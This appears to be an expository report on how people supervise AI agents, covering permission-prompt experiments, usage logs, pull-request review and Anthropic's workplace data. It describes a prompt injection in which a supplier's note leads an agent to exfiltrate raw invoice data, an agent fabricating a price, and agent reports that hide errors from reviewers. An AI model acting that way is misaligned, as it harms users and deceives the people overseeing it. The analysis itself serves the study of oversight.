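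The group that judged every action blocked 60% of those that went too far, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They read plain-language descriptions, and more than a third of the prompts concerned something they hadn't asked for. Yan also counted an action as going too far if the task didn't call for it, even if the person would have welcomed it. For example, 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would appreciate.

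### Errors that people look at and miss

A permission prompt sometimes lacks the information a person needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

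The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 |
| The same details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 |
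| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 |

Volunteers who saw the fullest prompts approved less than half as many malicious requests as those who saw the shortest, which suggests that many people approve bad requests because they can't judge them. Stating the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, seemed to help more than showing the log alone, but with 20 people per prompt the difference could be due to chance.

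Better information also makes delegating slower. People took 17 seconds longer to decide with the fullest prompt than with the shortest, which adds up to 28 minutes over 100 prompts. They still approved a quarter of the malicious requests, even though half of all requests were malicious. They would probably approve a larger share in ordinary work, where such requests are rare.

People who review finished work can examine all of it, but they may not know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent on six short tasks. On two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automated checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

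In most of the 43 cases where a defect remained, the participant had tried to check the code:

- In 6 cases, they relied on the automated checks alone.
- In 23, they did something more but nothing specific, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, they tested for a different problem.
- In 5, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it.
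- In 4, they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero, would have exposed the defect, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. Participants who left a defect in place usually didn't suspect it, and in 79% of these cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

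Skill seemed to matter. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Effort probably mattered too. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

An agent's description of its own work can make people less likely to suspect errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. When the agent couldn't find the youth price, it often made one up. This happened to six people, and only three of them noticed. In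 the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. With it, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds instead of 271. But the share of answers people judged correctly hardly changed (77% instead of 73%), and people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident (an average of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6).

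This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, in which easier checking led to fewer errors. The difference may be that the researchers who colored the maze route knew where it was wrong, whereas the browser display relied on the agent's own record. If the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display still marked it with a green check. Displays like this make checking faster, but they can't show errors that are missing from the record.

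### How rare errors affect checking

Participants in the programming experiment checked better once they knew that the agent's code could fail. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them which of their solutions were wrong. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. Their checks were better targeted, though they were no more likely to do extra ones. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but fatigue would have had the opposite effect.

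An agent's success may reduce people's attention just as quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. Still, one short task is probably too little to tire anyone, so a change in what people expected from the agent seems a more likely cause than fatigue.

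How much checking is reasonable depends on how rare errors are and how much damage they do. Suppose that reading a permission prompt properly takes an extra 15 seconds and lets a person catch every dangerous command. If one prompt in 50 is dangerous, they spend an extra 12.5 minutes reading for each one they catch, which is clearly worthwhile if a dangerous command could destroy a day's work. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, they spend about 42 extra hours for each one, and skimming makes sense unless the damage is severe. For the testers in Anthropic's experiment, a dangerous command did no damage, so approving without reading may have been reasonable.

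People caught a larger share of bad requests in the experiments where bad requests were common, which fits the idea that people check more carefully when they expect errors. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, prompts and participants, and none varied the error rate alone, so they can't show how much of the difference it explains.

### Taking part in planning and execution

People might judge an agent more accurately if they took part in its work as well as approving it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill, booking flights and planning a trip. An agent based on GPT-3.5, an old model much weaker than today's, wrote a plan and then carried it out. One group of participants could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out,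 a third could do both and a fourth could do neither.

Participants then said whether they trusted the plan. The researchers counted a judgment as calibrated if the participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. In every group, about 50% of judgments were calibrated. Since three of the agent's six original plans were perfect, someone who trusted all six would also have scored 50%. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. The plans were well organized and covered most of what the task required, and one participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

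Editing the agent's plan also had mixed effects on the results. In the currency exchange task, the agent had put two transactions into one step of the plan and carried out only one of them. Editing raised the share of correct results from zero to only 10% to 13%. Editing tended to make perfect plans worse. In the alarm-setting task, for example, the share of correct results fell from about 92% to 78%.

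Approving each step helped most with the trip, because the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even so, only 22% or 23% of people who could intervene got a correct result, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. Across all six tasks, the four groups got between 47% and 56% of results right, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Taking part in both stages required more mental effort.

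Current agents write better plans than GPT-3.5 did. Since editing did the most harm to plans that were already good, asking people to edit every plan is probably less useful now. But people may still trust flawed plans too much, because those from a better agent may look even more convincing.

Watching the agent as it works can help when people are willing to stop it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, which try to steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Supervising the agent made people less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of 16 tasks, mainly because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. Stopping an agent is easier than repairing its plan, since a person only has to notice that something looks wrong. But participants concentrated on the steps the agent was taking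 and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

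## Usage records: how checking changes as people use coding agents

Records of ordinary use show how people supervise agents in their own projects. Unlike the experiments, they contain no planted errors, so they don't show how many mistakes people miss. Companies that sell agents hold the largest collections of these records. Independent researchers mostly rely on sessions that developers chose to publish and on public code repositories, which show how people respond to an agent's finished work.

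### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have had. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 use it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

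Auto-approve use and interruptions can rise together because auto-approve removes the chance to refuse an action before it happens. Someone who approves each action can refuse a request to delete a folder, but someone using auto-approve has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

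The change of setting probably doesn't fully explain the rise from 5% to 9%. If new and experienced users interrupted equally often under the same setting, they would have to interrupt about 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with auto-approve to produce that rise (treating the share of sessions as a share of turns). A gap that large seems unlikely. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input under any setting.

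Many interruptions have little to do with checking. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the person already had enough help to continue alone.

Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead if experienced users' turns contain more actions. Five interruptions in 100 turns of five actions each come to one per 100 actions, but nine in 100 turns of 12 actions come to one per 133. Interruptions could therefore become more frequent per turn and rarer per action. (Anthropic doesn't report actions per turn by number of sessions. Five and 12 are its typical figures for novices and experts at a task, from a later study.)

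Watching an agent is realistic for a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, but much less so for the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Some users also run several agents at once. Among the most engaged users of the code editor Cursor, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But someone running three agents can watch only one closely, and even then can't interrupt a deletion that takes a second.

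The evidence therefore supports part of Anthropic's reading, since many people who turn off approvals still step in and so haven't stopped supervising. But the records don't show whether their supervision stays as effective, because nobody counted the errors that users missed.

The comparison also doesn't follow the same people over time. In a group of 100 new users, 20 might always auto-approve and 80 might never do so. If 15 of the 20 reach 750 sessions but only 20 of the 80 do, auto-approve would rise from 20% to 43% of sessions without anyone changing their habits. Anthropic describes the rise as a steady accumulation of trust, and some of it probably is. It also notes that users had to turn on auto-approve themselves, so part of the rise may reflect people discovering the setting.

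### Sessions that developers published

Baumann and colleagues independently analyzed sessions that open-source developers agreed to publish. Users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time. They found that Claude Code asked for clarification less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic reports that it asks more often.

These developers are letting agents write more of their code. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code (code saved to the project) rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Yet users objected to the agent's output about as often in those sessions as in others. This is some of the best evidence that people who delegate nearly everything still look at the output.

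Users may still not look closely enough. Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 committed lines, compared with 0.15 when the person and the agent both wrote code and 0.12 when the person wrote all of it. An automatic scanner counted the weaknesses, and the sessions differed in other ways, such as the kind of project. One plausible explanation is that users object to faults they can see when they run the program, such as a missing button, but miss security weaknesses because the program can still work normally.

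### Rejecting plans and approving actions

According to mid-2026 figures from Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic thinks the 97% suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for prompts, so refusals may have become rarer.

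The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users approve requests by reflex. If 3% of requests were bad, the rate would be 97% whether users refused exactly those or refused 3% at random, and the log records only the click. The experiment in which 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw makes the reflex explanation more convincing.

Many users have also chosen to see fewer permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets Claude Code run certain commands without asking, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% of users allowed every command, but another 43% allowed any command that starts a general programming tool such as Python. Such a rule permits almost everything, because an agent that may run any Python program can write one that deletes files. At some point,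 62% of users had turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

A standing approval rule takes a few seconds to set and removes every later prompt of the same kind. People's use of these rules is the clearest sign in the usage records that they act to reduce the effort of checking. It doesn't show how much checking they lose, though, since someone who was approving prompts by reflex loses very little.

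A minute spent reading plans can achieve more than a minute spent reading prompts to approve single actions. Suppose a plan takes two minutes to read and a prompt takes 15 seconds. At the reported rates, someone who reads everything spends about five minutes on plans for each one they reject and about eight minutes on prompts for each one they refuse. Rejecting a plan can also redirect hours of the agent's work, whereas refusing a prompt may change only one step.

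A plan is also easier for people to judge than a permission prompt, because it mostly concerns what they want. Reading it helps them finish specifying the task, since they can catch a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. To answer a permission prompt, they often have to decide whether a technical command is safe, which they may be unable to tell. If people want to spend less time on overhead, it makes sense for them to keep reading plans and drop most of the prompts.

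But the 39% doesn't mean that people catch most bad plans. Plans are optional, so people who ask for one probably intend to read it. They may also reject a sound plan because they have thought of something to add. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most people trusted the flawed plans. Even a good plan doesn't stop the agent from choosing a dangerous command later.

Software can do some of the checking of individual actions. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that allow such use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the sessions had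 all been flagged. The percentages don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes a similar move away from manual checks at Cursor. The share of AI-written changes committed without a manual step rose from about 10% to about 40% in a month, though someone may still review those changes later in a pull request.

### What people decide and what they leave to the agent

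Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or the agent. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions include which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

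With this division, the person doesn't have to describe the execution. But the agent makes the other 80% of the execution decisions, and the person learns whether they were good only by checking. The agent took about ten actions per prompt on average, compared with about eight when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions themselves and about 16 when they left more than 80% of the planning to the agent.

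The same study rated how much each person seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert. The rating measures knowledge of the subject, not of programming. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. At 240 words a minute, reading that output would take the novice two and a half minutes and the expert more than 13. Experts get more work from each prompt but have far more to check, and they probably don't read it all.

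Much of this difference reflects the work that experts do. When Anthropic compared people with similar tasks and occupations, in the same month and with the same family of models, each step up the five-point scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top. In the raw figures, the top of the scale has more than twice as many actions as the bottom.

People who knew the subject better also got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person seemed to achieve their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. After adjustment for differences in the work, novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A programming background mattered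 less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

These results fit the idea that people who know a subject specify tasks better and recognise more mistakes. But the measure of expertise is partly circular, because the model rated people on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. Someone who caught several errors would get a higher rating for doing so. The study therefore can't separate knowing a subject from checking well. It also didn't observe whether anyone used the finished work.

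A novice's lower success rate with an agent makes delegating less attractive in the break-even calculation. But a novice would also take longer to do the task alone, or might be unable to do it at all, so it isn't clear whether novices or experienced users save more time by delegating.

Experienced programmers also accept more of what agents write. Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents* summarises a study of Cursor users by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, in which acceptance of agent-written code was 6% higher for each standard deviation of experience. Experienced developers may give better instructions and so get better code, or they may be quicker to trust it. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that experienced developers more often asked the agent to plan or explain something rather than write code, which slightly supports the first explanation.

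### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Public repositories provide data on review that doesn't come from a vendor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of the pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the other 16%.

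In projects that had both agent and human pull requests, a person visibly took part in reviewing them at about the same rate, 30.1% for the agents' and 30.8% for the human ones. The records may also miss some checking, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. Duma and colleagues had to count such cases as no review.

The content of the reviews differed more. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Someone giving such an instruction may have read the code carefully or may only have seen that a test had failed. This makes comment counts hard to interpret, and results also differ between studies. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments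 than human ones, although all five agents' pull requests were merged faster.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the histories of 2,860 projects and found that review of agents' work became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the figure was about 12%, slightly below the rate for human pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. The median time to merge also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, though much of that time could be spent waiting.

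Projects that skipped some reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without human review, but only 25% of bug fixes. Skipping review of tests saves attention, and a faulty test does no direct harm to users. But developers rely on tests to check later changes, so a test that measures the wrong thing can let many errors through.

The next table shows who reviewed merged pull requests in an average project. Its figures for missing reviews are higher than 12% because they cover the whole period and give small projects the same weight as large ones.

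| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer who ran the agent or wrote the change | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on who counts as its author. If the agent is the author, the developer who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had one, compared with 48.0% of human ones. If the agent is only a tool, that developer is reviewing their own work, and only 25.4% of agents' pull requests had an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible. For catching errors, the developer's review is partly independent. They didn't write the code, so they may notice faults in it, but if their original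 request was mistaken, they are likely to overlook that mistake again.

In more recent samples from Amplifying, a website that tracks agents' pull requests on GitHub, the share of merged pull requests with a human reviewer fell from 55.7% in May and June 2026 to 45.5% in July and August. The samples contained only 230 and 268 pull requests, so chance could account for much of the drop. The rates in the later sample also varied by product, from 44.4% for Claude Code to 79.5% for GitHub Copilot, so a shift in which agents people use could change the average even if reviewers behaved the same.

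### Reviewers who approve more over time

People can review a larger share of pull requests while reviewing them less carefully. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents during seven months of 2025. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, which avoids comparing beginners with a different group of veterans. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of reviews, comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

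Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers didn't become more lenient in general. Agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, and a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that adjusting for size didn't remove the effect.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned that the agents deserved more trust, they had too much to review, or they approved out of habit. They favour habit because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved, because there would be less to fix. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could reflect a growing backlog but doesn't show how long they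 spent reading.

To tell justified trust from carelessness, researchers would need to know how many faulty changes reviewers approved at the beginning and end of the period. If the agents' error rate halved and reviewers caught the same share of errors, reviewers would approve more changes without being less careful.

### Tasks that leave no record

None of these records include tasks people did without opening an agent. When a developer corrects a typo by hand, no session log records it, so the logs can't show how often people bypass agents or whether overhead is the reason. If delegating became easier and the developer started handing over these corrections, Anthropic would see more short sessions but couldn't tell that the developer used to do the same work alone.

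The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected are the closest thing to a record of bypassing. In 25% of them, the person wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code or finding the cause of an error. These people already had an agent open, but they may have found it quicker to write the change than to describe it, or they may have tried the agent's version and thrown it away. The collection also leans towards successful work, as *AgentLogs* (2026) points out, because developers had to install a logging tool and save their sessions alongside their code. Someone who soon gave up on the agent and finished the job by hand may have left nothing to collect.

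Changes to the products also make comparisons over time harder. Before auto mode became Claude Code's default mode in August 2026, users who ran a session without manual approval had usually chosen to turn it off. Now they may never have changed the setting.

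## Workplace records: when there is more output than people can read

Usage records show what happens during a session, but not how much of someone's week the agents take up or what colleagues do with the results. An employer can learn more by combining session logs with headcount, calendars and staff surveys. Anthropic, which runs much of its own business with agents, did this in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The study also used output figures for several jobs, internal messages, hiring scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. Its authors think the company could be a leading indicator of changes elsewhere. They may be overestimating how well its experience will carry over, since few other employers build the agents their staff use.

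### Six agent hours for every employee hour

By August 2026, agents that employees had started themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, the researchers added up the running time of interactive sessions, including any sub-agents (agents that the first one starts), but left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They then divided the total by 40 hours per employee per week.

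Six to one comes to 240 agent hours per employee per week. That could be six agents running during office hours or fewer than two running day and night, so it doesn't mean that each employee supervises six agents all day. Sub-agents count separately, so a single instruction to an agent that starts five others can add about six agent hours in one hour. If shorter waits count as running time, as the 30-minute rule suggests, some of the hours are idle.

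But the figure leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, agents' hours first passed employees' hours in March 2026, counting these autonomous agents, while the August ratio covers only interactive ones. The ratio of agents' total hours to employees' hours therefore probably grew about sixfold or more in five months.

### Reading a week of output

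Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. They counted tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

$$\text{reading hours} = \frac{\text{tokens} \times 0.75}{250 \times 60} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{20{,}000}.$$

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results for four departments. The last column follows from the formula.

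| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 6.4 million |

Someone in marketing can still choose to read everything. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the output, so even a conscientious engineer has to leave most of it unread.

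Reading time is only a rough guide to checking time. Code takes longer to read than prose, and tracing a figure to its source takes longer than reading it. But much of the output, such as progress notes and drafts that the agent later replaced, probably doesn't need reading. If an engineer needs to read only the final changes, and these make up 3% of the text, reading them still takes almost 13 hours a week.

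### Agents that wait for a person

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that in interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, points out that they never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

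An idle agent draws no wages and uses little computing power, so its waiting costs little. Suppose an agent works for six minutes and then needs six minutes of a person's attention, to read the result and write the next instruction. With two agents, the person is always busy and gets through ten results an hour. With five agents, the person still gets through ten, because they have no more attention to give. Each agent now works for six minutes and waits for 24, so it is idle 80% of the time.

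Reducing the agents' waiting time can do more harm than the waiting. If the person spends three minutes on each result instead of six, the five agents' idle time falls from 80% to 60% and the number of results doubles. A manager who looked only at those two figures would see an improvement and miss that each result gets half as much attention. This worry is not just theoretical, since one Anthropic employee described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

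Sometimes the delay matters because something else depends on the result. A startup founder told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, that eight hours is too long to leave agents blocked. The founder no longer sleeps through the night because an agent might finish or need something at any time.

People also have to decide which agent to help first. An engineer at Anthropic compared agents to small children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this with an older paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues, who argued that automation needs a model of what the people around it are doing and intend to do. Without one, an agent can't tell when an interruption is worthwhile, so the person has to open each request to find out.

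### How many agents one person can supervise

In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, software engineer Osmani (2026) advises developers to run only as many agents as they can review properly, a number that for most people is "a low single digit". Osmani bases this on experience and gives no measurements.

The example of the waiting agents suggests why a single number won't fit all work. If an agent works alone for $w$ minutes and then needs $a$ minutes of attention, one person can keep up with

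$$N = 1 + \frac{w}{a}$$

agents. With six minutes of each, the limit is two. An agent that works for an hour and then needs ten minutes of attention raises it to seven. The formula assumes that the person does nothing else and stays equally attentive all day, so the practical limit is lower.

Switching between agents further reduces how many one person can keep up with. Osmani describes having to rebuild the context after each switch. If that takes four minutes, the attention needed in the first example rises from six minutes to ten, and one person can no longer keep up with two agents. Osmani recommends reviewing several agents' work in one sitting and not running tasks in parallel that depend mainly on judgement, such as finding a strange bug.

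Nothing in the software stops people from exceeding their limit. Osmani expects people who do to review code superficially, or to accept it because they no longer have the attention to form an opinion. They may not notice, because running 20 agents feels productive.

### Meta-work

Anthropic's employees have responded to the volume of agent output partly by building tools to manage it. Wilmers and colleagues call the work of managing agents meta-work, and its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22% in about a year. It reached 29% in infrastructure, the highest share of any department. Employees have built an agent that sorts other agents' requests by importance and have set up one agent to review another's output. They also write specifications for runs with many agents and give agents performance reviews.

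The researchers obtained the percentages by running an automatic classifier on a sample of 2,000 one-line session summaries. It counted a session as meta-work if the employee was, for example, writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing for other agents, building a monitoring dashboard or documenting how to work with agents. The figure for a single department comes from only part of the sample, so it is less reliable than the overall figure.

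Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), relaying a Guardian article, describes the 22% as a share of employees' time. But a share of sessions can differ greatly from a share of time, since a session on a dashboard might take five minutes and one on a contract three hours.

The 22% also leaves out much of the delegation overhead. When a lawyer reads an agent's draft contract and asks for corrections, the classifier would probably count the session as legal work, but the break-even calculation counts that time as checking. Meta-work is closer to that calculation's $K$, the effort shared across many tasks. Someone who spends ten hours on a tool that saves two minutes per request breaks even after 300 requests. With five agents that each make six requests a day, that takes ten working days. However, if the tool wrongly ranks an important request last, the delay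 could outweigh the time saved.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 staff survey, 20% of the answers to an open question about how AI had changed daily work described a role "shifting from actually doing work to managing Claudes". The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company tripled in size over that time, which explains part of the increase, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who don't manage people.

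Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic discourages private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages, presumably in part because agents can't use what nobody has written down. If so, employees do some of the work of giving agents context throughout the day, before they delegate a task.

### Whether less reading has made the code worse

Anthropic's engineers were committing 5.1 times as many separate code changes as in December 2025. To separate the effect of agents from the effect of the company's growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who didn't. They measured each engineer against their own earlier output and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose sharply after engineers took up agents. The researchers caution that engineers didn't adopt agents at random, and that an increase in code doesn't necessarily mean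 the code is better.

To examine quality, they compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had committed in the same month and folder. They found no difference in how much code disappeared within 90 days or how often someone explicitly reverted it. Comparing within one person and folder is a good precaution, because a careless engineer or a fragile part of the program affects both kinds of code. But engineers may give agents the easier changes, which would hide a difference in quality.

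Reverts also depend on someone finding the fault. Suppose 4% of human changes and 8% of agents' changes are faulty. If people find half of the faults in the human changes within 90 days but only a quarter of those in the agents' changes, they revert 2% of each. People may well find a smaller share of the faults in code they didn't write and haven't read. Security weaknesses can stay hidden for much longer than 90 days, and Baumann and colleagues found them more often where agents wrote nearly all the code.

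The comparison still makes it less likely that agents' code at Anthropic is far worse, since people would have noticed some of the extra faults. But even at the same revert rate, an engineer who makes five times as many changes has five times as many faulty changes to deal with.

### Criticism from outside Anthropic

Anthropic published summary figures and charts but not the underlying data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the report is written from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares and lacks an assessment by outside auditors. Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing at the time. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

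Posada's objection weakens some figures more than others. A company looking for investors has a motive to exaggerate how much its staff produce. It has less reason to admit that they can't read it all, although saying so also makes the agents sound productive. The reading estimate at least uses simple arithmetic with stated assumptions, so an outsider can recalculate it for a different reading speed.

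Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "shortsighted" to hire fewer junior staff while shifting software work to AI. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hiring fewer juniors could eventually leave fewer people with the practice needed to check the work. Baker also found it strange to describe human attention as a bottleneck.

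METR, an outside assessor, had access to Anthropic's internal evidence on a related question, how much AI speeds up the company's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR also thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A similar audit of the employment study would only partly answer Posada's objection, because readers would have to trust the auditor's judgement without seeing the evidence.

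### Measuring oversight of agents

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures to help the public follow AI development inside the leading companies. They cover how much AI research AI itself performs, how companies allocate computing power, and how well companies can oversee and intervene in what agents do on their systems. Anthropic published internal figures and plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measures.

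Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that agents pass dozens of tasks to sub-agents and describes the concern that AI could gradually take over consequential decisions, such as the direction of research.

The reading estimate counts text, while this measure covers actions, such as running a command or changing a file. A company could do well on only one of them. For example, software could screen every action an agent takes and still miss a wrong financial forecast, because basing a forecast on outdated assumptions isn't a forbidden action.

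Any measure of oversight also has to separate reviewing actions from stopping bad ones. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers saw every one and refused 13.6%. If software reviewed only 80% of actions but caught dangerous ones at the 89% rate from that experiment, it would stop 71% of them. The testers would still score higher on coverage. To measure how well oversight works, a company has to know which actions were bad, for example by planting some.

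### When colleagues do the checking

For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic also conducted 66 interviews at 58 other companies that use Claude. All are Anthropic customers, and interviews can reveal a problem without showing how common it is.

People who delegate to AI often leave the reading to someone else. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the "Claude grenade", as when a heavy user hands the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions. Others had Claude write emails to the whole company, and one colleague replied that they weren't going to read them. By Huxiu's account, such a message takes a few seconds to send and more than ten minutes to understand. With 30 recipients, that is over five hours of reading, which a record of the sender's session would not show.

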